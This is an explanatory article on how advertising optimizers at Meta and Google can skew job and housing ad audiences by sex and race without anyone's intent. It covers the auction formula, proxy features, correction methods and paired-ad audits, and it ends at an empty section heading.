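# Discrimination by optimizers without intent, and what declared intent leaves out

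## How an advertiser's goal becomes a choice of who sees the ad

An optimizer is a system that chooses actions to raise a score, such as expected clicks per dollar. The large advertising platforms use optimizers to decide who sees which ad, including ads for jobs, homes and loans. Such a system can sort people by sex or race even when nobody asks it to or gives it data on those traits. Computer scientists, regulators and lawyers have spent about a decade working out how that happens and who should be held responsible.

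Suppose a parcel company needs warehouse workers and would be glad to hire men or women. It places an ad on Facebook and Instagram that invites applicants of any sex, and sets the audience to all adults within 15 miles of the warehouse. After a week, about two thirds of the people who have seen the ad are men. The company and its figures are fictional, but the ad goes through the steps that Meta, which owns both platforms, describes for real ads.

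### What the company fills in

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019), a study of Facebook's ad system, divides the process into ad creation by the advertiser and ad delivery by the platform. During creation, the advertiser supplies the ad (headline, text, picture and link), says how much it will pay, and chooses who may see the ad, which is called targeting.

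Advertisers have little choice over the audience for a job ad, because platforms have closed off most targeting that touches protected attributes, which are traits, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts different treatment. The Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists seven for housing: race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a set of rules last updated in May 2026, requires advertisers to label job ads as such, and in the United States, Canada and Europe the label locks most targeting options. The audience must include all genders and all ages from 18 up. Advertisers cannot target by ZIP code or exclude areas, and any point they select on the map must have a radius of at least 15 miles (15 kilometers in Europe). Google's *Employment in personalized advertising* similarly bars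 targeting by gender, age, parental status or ZIP code in the United States and Canada.

The parcel company's decision to target every adult nearby is weak evidence of its attitude to women, because an employer who wanted only men would have to fill in nearly the same form.

In a sample from Meta's developer documentation, the advertiser selects link clicks as the goal, bids $1.50 a click, sets a daily budget of $10 and pays each time the ad appears on a screen (an impression). Suppose the parcel company enters the same settings for the rest of its order.

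### How the platform picks

Delivery is the platform's choice of which people in the targeted audience see the ad. The platform makes this choice separately for each ad slot. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta, describes the company's process. When someone scrolls toward an ad slot, the system gathers the ads that could be shown to that person, passes them through several ranking stages and enters them in an auction.

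The highest bidder does not always win. As Meta's *How Instagram ads use machine learning* explains, the slot goes to the ad with the highest "total value score". Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, write the score out:

**Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The bid is what the action is worth to the advertiser. The estimated action rate is the probability that this person will take the action the advertiser selected, here clicking the link. The quality score reflects factors such as how often people hide the ad and whether it uses clickbait. Multiplying the bid by the rate gives the value of a single impression: at $1.50 a click, showing the ad to someone with a 2% chance of clicking is worth 3 cents. (Timmaraju and colleagues write the same sum with only two terms,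 because their "advertiser bid" is already the value of one impression.) Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes a design similar to Meta's, in which ads are ranked on bids, campaign goals and quality.

On Meta, advertisers generally set a budget, and the platform bids for each user on their behalf. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta's machine learning sets all three values in the formula, and advertisers see neither the bids nor how much they paid to reach each user.

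The estimated action rate is the term that depends most plainly on the person seeing the ad, and it comes from a model of past behavior. Meta (2025) describes its main advertising model as learning from the content of ads and from what people do with both ads and ordinary posts. The inputs include each user's activity history and attributes such as age and location. *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (Meta, 2026) describes a large model that runs in the background and condenses thousands of a person's clicks, views and purchases into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the person without reference to any ad. A faster model then combines that summary with recent activity and the candidate ad to weigh the person's past behavior against that specific ad. An ad that started an hour ago has almost no record, so the prediction must rely on its words and pictures and on how people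 responded to similar ads.

Suppose two people in the parcel company's audience, Daniel and Maria, live on the same street. People with histories like Daniel's have clicked on warehouse ads somewhat more often than people with histories like Maria's. The best competing ad is worth the same for both.

| | Daniel | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | 150 cents | 150 cents |
| Estimated action rate | 2.0% | 1.2% |
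| Bid × rate | 3.0 cents | 1.8 cents |
| Ad quality score | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Total value of the job ad | 3.5 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Total value of the best rival ad | 2.8 cents | 2.8 cents |
| Ad shown | Job ad | Rival ad |

The model gives Maria a 1.2% chance of clicking and Daniel a 2.0% chance, rather than classing her as uninterested. But each slot holds only one ad, so the auction turns this difference in degree into a result where Daniel sees the ad and Maria doesn't. At the company's existing bid, she would have needed a predicted chance of about 1.53% to see it. The company could also have reached her by bidding $1.92 a click, but it has no way of knowing that.

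Over many auctions the rivals vary, so the result is less stark. Suppose 1,000 men like Daniel and 1,000 women like Maria have one ad slot each, and the best rival's value is spread evenly between 1 and 5 cents. The job ad then wins 625 of the men's slots and 325 of the women's, so 66% of the people who see it are men.

That result is a skew, meaning a demographic difference between the people who see an ad and a stated baseline, whatever the cause. Against an audience that is half male, the skew is 16 percentage points, but its size depends on the baseline chosen. Timmaraju and colleagues weight the eligible audience by how many ads its members see in total, so heavy users count for more. If men accounted for 55% of all ad impressions in the area, the same delivery would have a skew of 11 points.

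Skew can also arise without any difference in predicted interest. Suppose Maria's predicted interest is 2.0%, the same as Daniel's, so the job ad is worth 3.5 cents for both. If other advertisers compete harder for women and the best rival ad for Maria's slot is worth 4 cents, Daniel sees the job ad and Maria does not. Ali and colleagues call this a market effect, in which some users are more valuable to advertisers in general and an advertiser with a small budget tends to lose the auctions for them. If those users are mostly of one sex, a small budget is enough to skew the audience.

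The system then learns from the results of showing the ad. Meta says its models get better at predicting the action rate as more people respond to an ad. Whether this helps Maria depends on whether the first estimate was right. In the example, 325 women saw the ad, and at a rate of 1.2% about four of them would click. At a true rate of 2.0%, the expected number would be six or seven, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. If the first estimate is too low, the system therefore gathers little evidence of the error, partly because the low estimate keeps the ad off women's screens. But if 1.2% is correct, more data will confirm it, and a better model will skew the audience just as much.

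In practice, platforms also hold back an ad when the same advertiser has just won that user's attention, and they spread a budget over the day. Ali and colleagues found these methods poorly documented. Meta runs a correction system, not included in the numbers above, that adjusts bids to bring the delivered audience closer to the eligible one. Meta built it for US housing ads and, as Imana and colleagues reported in 2025, voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads.

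### What the company wants, what it selects, and what the model learns

The parcel company wants workers, but it doesn't state that goal in its ad order. Meta's *Bidding overview*, updated in June 2026, lists the options it can choose from, including link clicks, landing page views, reach, leads, conversions, app installs and post engagement. The closest to a hire is probably a conversion, which could be a completed application form. None of the options concerns the makeup of the audience.

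The selection has large effects because Meta uses it "to decide which people get your ad". Meta gives the example of two campaigns, both labeled "app installs". If the optimization goal is reach, $10 buys views by about 1,000 different people a day. If the goal is installs, the advertiser offers $10 for each install, and Meta shows the ad to people who are more likely to install the app. If the parcel company had selected reach, predictions about clicking should have mattered far less, although the market effect would have remained.

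An optimizer's objective is the score its operator sets it to raise, not what the operator hopes to achieve. (Meta's menus use "objective" for the campaign's label, which Meta says has no direct effect on the bid.) The operator is the person or organization that uses the optimizer, and here there are two. The parcel company picks clicks from the menu, while Meta builds the model, writes the auction formula and decides what counts as success for either.

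The model succeeds when it predicts accurately. Meta reports the model's accuracy as normalized entropy, which is the error in its predicted probabilities divided by the error of a forecast that gives everyone the average rate, so lower is better. For the business, Meta reports 6% more conversions on Instagram, 3% more conversions on Facebook and 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook, from this design together with other changes to its models. A balanced pool of applicants does not improve any of these figures. If men and women click at different rates, a model that ignored the difference would predict less accurately and score worse.

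The goals of getting clicks and getting applications can conflict even when nobody cares about fairness. Suppose one in ten men who click go on to apply, compared with one in five women. Showing the ad to Daniel then yields an application 0.20% of the time, and showing it to Maria yields one 0.24% of the time, so Maria is the better prospect for the company. The optimizer still ranks Daniel higher, because the company selected clicks as its goal and he is more likely to click. The skew in this example serves none of the company's purposes, including its commercial ones.

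### The question

Declared intent is what an operator, or an AI agent acting for one, says it is trying to do. The parcel company says it wants applicants of any sex, and Meta says its auction picks the ad that "maximizes value for both people and businesses". Even if both are sincere, a woman who lives near the warehouse is only about half as likely as the man next door to see the ad. Ali and colleagues describe such an outcome as one the advertiser "may not have intended or be aware of", and Meta's researchers write that a sizeable gap between the audience eligible to see an ad and the audience that sees it might indicate "unintentional unfairness" in the ranking system.

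If every declared goal is benign, it is hard to say where the discrimination comes from and who is responsible for it. The company chose clicks as its goal and paid for the result, but it never saw the estimated action rates. It could have seen part of the outcome, because Facebook gave advertisers a breakdown of each ad's audience by age and gender while the ad was running, though in 2019, when Ali and colleagues wrote, it gave none by race. Meta held the predictions and ran the auction, but it did not write the ad, and it had barred the company from targeting by sex.

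## Proxies: how an optimizer recovers a trait it was never given

Meta's rules keep the parcel company from targeting its ad by sex, but the delivery model still predicts clicks from each person's past behavior, which differs between men and women. One remedy is to withhold the trait from the model as well, which computer scientists call blindness, or "fairness through unawareness". Most of them consider it weak, because the model can often reach much the same predictions through other features.

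### What makes a feature a proxy

A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute and influences a decision because of that information. ZIP codes are the standard example. Where Black and white families live in different neighborhoods, a ZIP code predicts race, and a lender that avoids certain ZIP codes can turn away Black applicants without asking anyone's race. American banks and insurers did this deliberately in the mid-twentieth century, a practice called redlining, but an optimizer can do the same without anyone planning it.

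A feature that correlates with a trait is a proxy for it only if the feature is used because of that correlation. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle hemoglobin variant, used to predict who will get sickle cell anemia. The test result correlates with race, and the prediction depends heavily on the result. But it does so because the variant causes the disease, so it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race.

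The same feature can be a proxy for one trait and only correlated with another. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, imagine a life insurer whose pricing model charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so membership predicts claims. If the insurer added each applicant's genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so it is a proxy for genetic risk. If the insurer added race instead, membership would probably predict claims as well as before, so it is not a proxy for race, even though Black applicants would still pay more.

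We can test whether a feature is a proxy by adding the trait to the model and seeing how much of the feature's predictive power is left. The answer can be a matter of degree, and Prince and Schwarcz count a practice as proxy discrimination if its usefulness comes even partly from its effect on the protected group.

Other writers define "proxy" differently. Some of the writers Tschantz surveys call any correlate a proxy, while *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) reserves the term for strong predictors of the trait. The looser definition covers nearly everything, since almost any interesting fact about a person correlates at least weakly with race or sex. The stricter one is more useful, but nobody can apply it just by reading a list of a model's inputs.

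### One audience, two possible causes

Suppose 500 men and 500 women could see the parcel company's ad, and the budget covers 500 impressions, one per person. Men click 3% of the time and women 1%. The system has no data on sex, only a flag for people who recently watched videos about trucks. 80% of the men and 20% of the women have the flag. Among people of the same sex, those with the flag are no more likely to click than those without it.

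The flag therefore picks out 400 men and 100 women. On average, the men produce 12 clicks and the women produce one, so flag holders click at a rate of 2.6%. Of the other 500 people, the 100 men produce three clicks and the 400 women produce four, a rate of 1.4%. An optimizer that has learned these two rates will spend the whole budget on flag holders. The audience is then 80% male, and the company can expect 13 clicks instead of the 10 it would get by picking people at random. With data on sex, the optimizer would have shown the ad to the 500 men, for an expected 15 clicks, so using the flag brings three of the five extra clicks possible with that data.

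If sex instead has no influence of its own, and people who like trucks are keener on warehouse work, then men and women both click 2.6% of the time if they have the flag and 1.4% if they don't.

| | People | Click rate if sex drives clicks | Click rate if interest in trucks drives clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with the flag | 400 | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Men without it | 100 | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Women with the flag | 100 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
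| Women without it | 400 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| **Everyone with the flag** | 500 | **2.6%** | **2.6%** |
| **Everyone without it** | 500 | **1.4%** | **1.4%** |

The optimizer uses only the two bottom rows, which are the same in both columns, so in both cases it ranks people the same way, buys the same audience and predicts the same 13 clicks. The flag is a proxy if sex drives clicks and a correlate if interest in trucks drives them, but nothing in the model or its training data shows which is true.

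With data on sex, the analyst could check whether the women who carry the flag click at 1% or at 2.6%, but this campaign produces too little data to tell. A hundred women would yield about one click at the lower rate and two or three at the higher, and chance alone could explain the difference.

The two cases also differ in how well the flag identifies the people most likely to click. If sex drives clicks, the 100 men without the flag miss the ad although they are as likely to click as any other man, and 100 women see it although they are no more likely to click than the women who don't. If interest in trucks drives clicks, everyone who sees the ad is more likely to click than everyone who misses it.

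### How weak clues add up

A single flag is a crude guide to anyone's sex, but large platforms have thousands of facts about each user. Suppose a system has ten features, each 1.5 times as common among men as among women (60% of men have each one, say, and 40% of women), and suppose the features are independent of one another within each sex. For a person picked at random from a population that is half male, the odds of being a man start at 1 to 1. Each feature the person has multiplies those odds by 1.5. For someone with all ten, the odds are

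**1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1**

which is a probability of about 98%.

Only about six men in 1,000 and one woman in 10,000 have all ten features. But a missing feature is also evidence, since it divides the odds of being a man by 1.5. For a person with seven of the ten, those odds are about 5 to 1. Guessing the more likely sex for each person would be right 60% of the time with one feature, 73% with ten, and 98% with a hundred. Real features overlap (people who watch truck videos probably follow truck pages too), so each adds less than this calculation assumes, but a large platform has far more than a hundred.

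The model weights each feature by how well it predicts clicks, without needing to infer anyone's sex. If men click more, features common among men tend to get positive weights, and the total rises the more a person's history resembles a typical man's.

In the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) calls the problem "redundant encodings", meaning that the data contain the same information many times over. Barocas adds that there is no obvious way to decide how strongly a relevant feature must correlate with a protected trait to warrant concern.

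Deleting the trait therefore removes only one copy of the information, and deleting the best-known proxy removes little more. If the platform in the example dropped the truck videos, someone with the other nine features would still have odds of 38 to 1.

Deleting a proxy can even increase discrimination. In a simulation in *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), the outcome depended mainly on whether two features matched, which happened about equally often in both groups (75% and 80% of the time). Both features were also proxies for group membership. Deleting one of them and retraining the model raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%. The retrained model could no longer use the match, so it had to rely on the remaining feature, which differed between the groups far more than the match rate did.

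### Why the trait seems to predict anything

A proxy is useful to an optimizer only if the trait behind it helps predict the score. Prince and Schwarcz argue that when the trait does help, and no neutral data capture the same information more directly, proxy discrimination by a machine-learning model is "virtually inevitable". Banning the obvious proxies then leads the model to less obvious ones, which become more accurate with more data.

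That argument depends on why the trait predicts the outcome. Sometimes the trait causes the outcome, as in Prince and Schwarcz's example of the gene for Huntington's disease, which practically determines who will develop it. A health insurer's model with no access to genetic tests could infer the same risk from family history or visits to a support group's website, and no neutral fact would predict the disease better than the gene.

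In other cases the trait stands in for something that is hard to measure. Young women tend to drive more safely than young men, so sex predicts car insurance claims. The cause is how carefully people drive, which insurers have had little data on. Devices that record sudden stops now measure this more directly, and as those records become more common, sex and its proxies add less to a model's predictions.

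The trait may also stand in for something easy to measure that the model lacks. If a job requires tall people and the application form omits height, a model might use Netflix viewing habits to predict sex, and through sex, height. Adding height to the form solves that problem. So extra data can strengthen proxies or make them useless, depending on whether the data describe the trait or what the trait stands in for. Usually several of these links operate together. Women's longer lives, for example, reflect hormones, smoking and drinking habits, and social roles that nobody measures well. Prince and Schwarcz concede that predicting how much a particular model will rely on proxies is "immensely difficult, if not impossible".

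All of this assumes that the outcome in the data is accurate. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), an influential law review article, explains how an algorithm can inherit prejudice from the people whose past decisions it learns from. Suppose an employer trains a model on managers' past ratings to find good workers. Men and women did equally good work, but the managers rated 30% of the men as good and only 10% of the women. These rates are ten times the click rates in the earlier example, so a model with only the truck flag would again put flag holders first, and it would be predicting the ratings correctly.

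Data on sex would help less here than in the click example. They would show that the ratings differ between men and women, but not whether their work differs too. To find that out, the employer needs a measure of the work that doesn't come from the managers.

A label can also be flawed without anyone being prejudiced. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a widely used American health algorithm meant to find the patients with the greatest needs. Its designers used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. The algorithm favored white patients, and fewer Black patients got the support they needed. The parcel company's use of clicks as a stand-in for applications has a similar weakness.

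Finally, a feature that matters for the job may be more common in one group. If the company needed forklift drivers and more men than women held a forklift license, an accurate model would select more men, even if it could not infer anyone's sex. Barocas and Selbst also describe this case, in a passage that Prince and Schwarcz quote, noting that criteria that correctly sort people by likely job performance can also sort them by protected group. Prince and Schwarcz complain that most writing on the subject fails to distinguish this from the use of proxies. The remedies differ, since removing the license from the model would make it worse at finding drivers and would not address why fewer women have one.

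### Training with the trait and predicting without it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to take out what a feature owes to the trait while keeping the rest. They treat the problem as what statisticians call omitted variable bias. When a model leaves out something that matters, the features that correlate with it absorb part of its effect. In the simplest case,

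**apparent effect of the flag = its own effect + effect of sex × difference in the share of men**

If only sex affects clicks, the flag has no effect of its own. Being a man adds 2 percentage points to the click rate, and men make up 80% of flag holders and 20% of everyone else. The click rate is therefore 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points higher among flag holders (2.6%) than among everyone else (1.4%), which makes the flag appear to have an effect.

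In this method, the analyst first trains the model with the trait included, so that the model assigns the trait's effect to the trait itself and not to the other features. Then, to make predictions, the analyst gives everyone the average value for the trait. In the example, each person counts as half male and half female, so two people with the same history get the same score whatever their sex.

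The table below applies this to the two causes already described and to a mixture of them. In the mixture, being a man adds 1 point and the flag adds 0.6. A model without data on sex would give 2.6% and 1.4% in all three cases.

| Predicted click rate after averaging | Sex drives clicks | Both matter | Interest in trucks drives clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the flag | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
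| People without it | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

If sex drives clicks, the flag loses all its influence. The optimizer then favors no one, the audience is balanced on average, and the company expects 10 clicks. If interest in trucks drives clicks, nothing changes, and the company keeps its 13 clicks and its mostly male audience. In the second case, deleting the flag would have lost the company three clicks without removing any proxy. Pope and Sydnor claim this advantage for their method, saying that it eliminates proxy effects but predicts more accurately than a rule that bans contentious variables outright. They demonstrated it on data from an American program that profiles unemployed workers.

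In the mixed case, half of the flag's apparent effect came from sex. The method removes that half, but flag holders still rank first, so with a fixed budget of 500 impressions the audience is still 80% male. The correction would matter more for an insurance premium, which changes with the size of the prediction. In an ad auction, it would matter only where a smaller gap changed who won the slot.

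The method also only partly corrects biased labels. If managers underrated women because they were women, the model attributes the gap to sex and the averaging removes it. If they underrated everyone who lacked the flag, the bias looks like a real effect of the flag and remains.

The main objection is that somebody has to collect the trait and use it. Many organizations don't have it, and in some settings the law forbids them to ask. Platforms know the sex that most users report, but race is harder to determine. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta's correction system estimates race from a user's surname and ZIP code, with a method that gives only probabilities. ZIP codes are useful here because they carry information about race, which also makes them risky in targeting.

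Using the trait also raises a legal difficulty. United States law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms a group without adequate justification. Cofone writes in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that the two conflict, because a decision maker must not consider the trait if it is to avoid disparate treatment but must consider it to avoid disparate impact. Pope and Sydnor's method partly avoids this conflict because a person's own sex doesn't enter their score, but sex still affects the weights used to compute everyone's score. Cofone prefers to alter the data before training the model, which also requires knowing who belongs to which group.

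Prince and Schwarcz suggest requiring firms to collect the data and disclose them in summary form. The click example supports them on at least one point, since a company that holds no data on sex cannot tell whether it is relying on a proxy or on a harmless correlate.

### What happened when Facebook removed the inputs

Facebook tried blindness on a large scale after a lawsuit. It had long offered a tool called Lookalike Audiences, which takes a list of people uploaded by an advertiser, such as its customers, and finds other users who share "common qualities" with them. The tool is part of targeting, so it runs before the delivery system picks anyone. In March 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and brokers keep housing ads from protected groups. Under the settlement of March 2019, Facebook built a modified tool for housing, job and credit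 ads called Special Ad Audiences, which worked the same way but ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, interests and ZIP code.

For a time both versions were available, and Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the audiences they produced in *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”*. To compare them by sex, they drew seven lists of 10,000 people from New York's voter records, with the share of men ranging from 0% to 100%. From each list they made a Lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience, each of about 2.3 million Americans, and ran the same ad to both in the last months of 2019. They used a bland ad for Google's search engine because Facebook automatically recognizes job ads and would not have let one run to a Lookalike audience.

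When the list contained only women, the ad reached about 96% women with the Lookalike audience and 91% with the Special Ad audience. When the list contained only men, the ad reached over 99% and over 95% men, respectively. For some of the lists that mixed women and men, the two tools' results were statistically indistinguishable. Removing the inputs reduced the skew by a few points at most.

These figures describe the people who saw the ads, so they include the effects of delivery. A list that was half male, for instance, led to a Lookalike audience about 70% male. But delivery affected both tools and cannot explain why the audiences followed the lists so closely. The researchers chose the people on the single-sex lists by sex and otherwise at random. Any feature that helped the tool find similar people was therefore useful largely because it correlated with sex, as the strict definition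 of a proxy requires.

Facebook gave advertisers no breakdown by race, so the team measured racial skew indirectly, without running ads. They gave the tools lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters from North Carolina, and kept separate reference lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters. Facebook shows advertisers an estimate of how many people an ad could reach in a day, and lets them exclude a list. In one illustration, excluding the white reference list lowered an audience's estimated reach from 397,000 to 360,000, a difference of 37,000. The reference list had an estimated reach of 81,000 on its own, so about 46% of its active users were in the audience.

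| List given to the tool | Tool | Share of Black reference list in the audience | Share of white reference list in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

Given the list of Black voters, Special Ad Audiences produced a slightly more skewed audience than the tool it replaced. Repeated tests with fresh samples confirmed this difference but found no significant difference for white voters. The new tool ignored ZIP codes, the proxy for race that people usually name first, but this did not reduce the skew. The evidence is weaker than for sex because most people in these audiences were not on the North Carolina lists, so their race was unknown.

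The team then acted as an employer seeking more people like its current staff. They chose Facebook, whose employees' email addresses they could guess, and uploaded 12 million short combinations of letters followed by "@fb.com". About 11,000 matched real users. When they sent a generic job ad to the resulting Special Ad audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the people reached, compared with 15% for the random audience. Facebook reported at the time that 63% of its employees were men, so the ad's audience was more male than the workforce it was supposed to resemble. This was a single test with one employer, and it doesn't show how much the tool relied on sex and how much on things that interest software engineers, so it is weaker evidence about proxies than the voter lists.

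Facebook had removed the inputs it promised to remove, and Sapiezynski and colleagues did not accuse it of breaking the settlement. They considered the result a natural consequence of how such systems work. *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, published in 2021, also found that Special Ad Audiences leaned toward whichever racial group dominated the advertiser's list. It used data collected in January 2020 and again a year later.

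In June 2022, when Meta settled a separate case with the Justice Department, it agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of the year, and it chose to withdraw the tool for job and credit ads too. Sapiezynski and colleagues had suggested going further and turning off delivery optimization for such ads until someone found a better solution, but Meta kept it running.

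## Skewed delivery: what audits of housing and job ads measured

The tests of Special Ad Audiences measured targeting and delivery together. To measure delivery alone, researchers have to hold everything else constant. Ali and colleagues developed a way to do this on Facebook in 2019, and later audits of ad delivery have built on their method.

### Why auditors run two ads

Suppose the parcel company's ad reaches 1,000 people and 660 of them are men. The platform's predictions about who will click may have caused the skew, but rival advertisers may have outbid the company for women, more men may have been online that week, or the area's Facebook users may have been mostly men. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had run into this problem in an earlier experiment. Their ads about science and technology careers reached more men than women, even though women were more likely to click. They suspected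 that women cost more to reach, but their experiment could not separate the price of an audience from the platform's predictions about it.

A paired-ad audit runs two ads at the same time, with the same targeting, budget and bidding. The parcel company could pair its ad with one for pharmacy assistants. The same people would be eligible to see both ads, and both would compete against the same other ads at the same hours. If women cost more to reach, both ads would reach fewer of them. So if the pharmacy ad's audience is only 48% male, the 18-point gap must come from how the platform delivers ads with different content, not from prices or men's and women's online habits.

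The gap could still be due to chance, so auditors compare it with the difference that random variation would typically produce:

**Z = (share of men in first audience − share of men in second audience) ÷ standard error**

**standard error = √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two audiences, and p is the share of men in the two combined. With 1,000 people in each audience, p is 57%, the standard error is 2.2 points and Z is 8.1. Ali and colleagues required a Z of at least 2.576, which chance alone would produce about 1% of the time. With 100 people in each audience, the same shares would give a Z of 2.57, just below that threshold.

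Pairing leaves it unclear whether the platform skewed delivery because of a guess it made beforehand or because of how people reacted to that particular ad. Men may respond to the warehouse ad more than women do in its first hour, and the system may then learn to show it to men. The platform would still be choosing the audience in that case. Telling the two causes apart takes further experiments.

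### Counting an audience by race

Facebook did not report an ad's audience by race, but it did report location, so Ali and colleagues used that as a stand-in. North Carolina publishes voter records that include each voter's race. From these the team built a list containing only white voters from some parts of the state, such as Raleigh–Durham, and only Black voters from other parts, such as Charlotte. When Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen the ad, the team counted a white viewer, and when it reported someone in Charlotte, they counted a Black viewer. About 10% of the ads reached people outside these areas, whose race the team could not infer. (The first version of the paper wrongly put this figure at 40–50%.)

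With this method, a regional difference can look like a racial one, for example if people in Raleigh care more about a product than people in Charlotte do. Auditors correct for this by running the ad again with a reversed list, which has Black voters from Raleigh and white voters from Charlotte, and adding the results together.

A list with equal numbers of Black and white voters does not guarantee a balanced audience, because Facebook cannot match every voter to an account. In their 2025 test of Meta's correction system, Imana and colleagues uploaded balanced lists and estimated that the users Meta matched were 43% Black and 57% white. An ad whose audience was 57% white in that test would show no skew relative to the people eligible to see it. This is another reason to compare two ads with each other rather than one ad with an even split.

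### The effect of the budget

Ali and colleagues first tested Lambrecht and Tucker's suspicion about prices. They ran the same ad several times at each of six daily budgets ($1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50). Men made up more than 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. The correlation between the budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ad targeted all American adults and −0.73 when it targeted users matched to random phone numbers.

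The ad and its targeting never changed, so neither can explain the trend. This pattern fits the market effect if women cost more to reach, but the team did not see the auction prices, so the evidence for that explanation is indirect. Whatever the cause, an employer that spends $1 a day will reach a more male audience than one that spends $50, even if both place identical ads and are equally keen to hire women.

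In the remaining experiments, the team gave the ads they compared equal budgets, typically $20 a day.

### The effect of the picture

The next experiments used two ads that the researchers expected to appeal to different sexes, one for a bodybuilding website and one for a site about cosmetics. Both targeted all adults in the United States, but the bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% men and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90% women.

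To find out which part of the ad mattered, the team removed the words and pictures and then put them back. With only the links left, the audiences were 48% and 40% male. Adding the text and headline changed little, but adding the picture brought back the full skew. Swapping the pictures on the cosmetics and bodybuilding ads narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The skew was present from the start of each run, before many people could have responded. In another test, the team let the two ads run for about six and a half hours and then swapped their pictures. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women had reversed. Men's and women's click rates did not change significantly, so a change in users' behavior probably did not cause the reversal.

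To rule out viewers' reactions as an explanation, the team then made 98% transparent copies of five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women. Each copy looked like a blank white square on a screen, but the file still contained the picture. The team ran the ten visible pictures, the ten transparent copies and five truly blank images as ads at the same time, with identical words and links.

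| Audience targeted | Men reached with "masculine" pictures | Men reached with "feminine" pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Users matched to random phone numbers | 43% | 39% |
| All adults in the United States | 58% | 44% |

The transparent copies reached the same mix of men and women as the visible originals, within the test's precision. People could not see the transparent pictures, so they cannot have responded differently to them. Ali and colleagues concluded that software was classifying the image files and that Facebook was using the results to choose an audience. They had no access to that software, so they could not determine which features it detected or how heavily Facebook weighted its output.

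These ads were optimized for reach because Facebook adjusted the contrast of pictures in click-optimized ads, which made the faint images visible again. So an advertiser who chooses reach instead of clicks may weaken the link between an ad's content and its audience, but cannot count on eliminating it.

### Job and housing ads

Skew has few legal consequences in cosmetics ads, but more in job and housing ads. In March 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sued Facebook over housing ads. The company replied that HUD had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system played a part in discrimination. Ali and colleagues looked for such evidence using the paired method.

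The first ads were for lists of the year's best albums, all targeted at the same North Carolina voters. The audience that saw them was 80% white for country music, 45% for a general top 30 and 13% for hip-hop. Most people would expect differences in this direction, which suggests that the method of counting by race worked.

The team then advertised 11 kinds of job, using realistic text and pictures and linking to real listings. Each job had five versions of its ad, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people. The ads ran for 24 hours with clicks as the goal. The most skewed audiences were as follows.

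| Job advertised | Audience by sex | Audience by race (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Lumber worker | 90% men | 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women | not among the extremes |
| Janitor | over 65% women | over 75% Black |
| Taxi driver | not among the extremes | 75% Black |

Eleven jobs make 55 pairs, and in that many comparisons a few differences might look significant by chance. The team therefore applied the standard Bonferroni correction, dividing their 1% threshold by 55. Most of the differences between jobs, by both sex and race, were still significant.

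Every job had the same targeting, bidding and timing, so neither competition from other advertisers nor anything the advertiser asked for can explain these gaps. The jobs did require different qualifications, which is a possible cause. A 2021 audit addressed this by choosing pairs of jobs with similar requirements.

The evidence on race in the job ads is weaker than the evidence on sex. The team used one list for these ads, with no reversed copy, so stronger interest in lumber work around Raleigh and Wilmington would have looked like stronger interest among white people. A 2022 repeat of the test for the same 11 jobs, with reversed lists, again found clear differences by race.

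The housing ads did use reversed lists. The team advertised homes to rent and to buy, at low and high prices, and ran the ads for 12 hours alongside a generic ad linking to Google. The estimated share of white users ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale. Delivery differed little by sex.

The generic ad helps interpret that range, because its audience was also a little over 70% Black. The luxury rental ads therefore reached about the same mix of people as an ad that had nothing to do with housing, while the ads for cheap houses reached more white users. Without the generic ad, a reader could easily have concluded that Facebook was steering luxury rentals toward Black users.

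The study cost a little over $8,500, and its authors warn that their results describe their own ads. Other lumber ads, with other pictures or much larger budgets, might reach a different audience. Still, the results show that an advertiser who targets broadly may not reach a broad audience.

### The person in the picture

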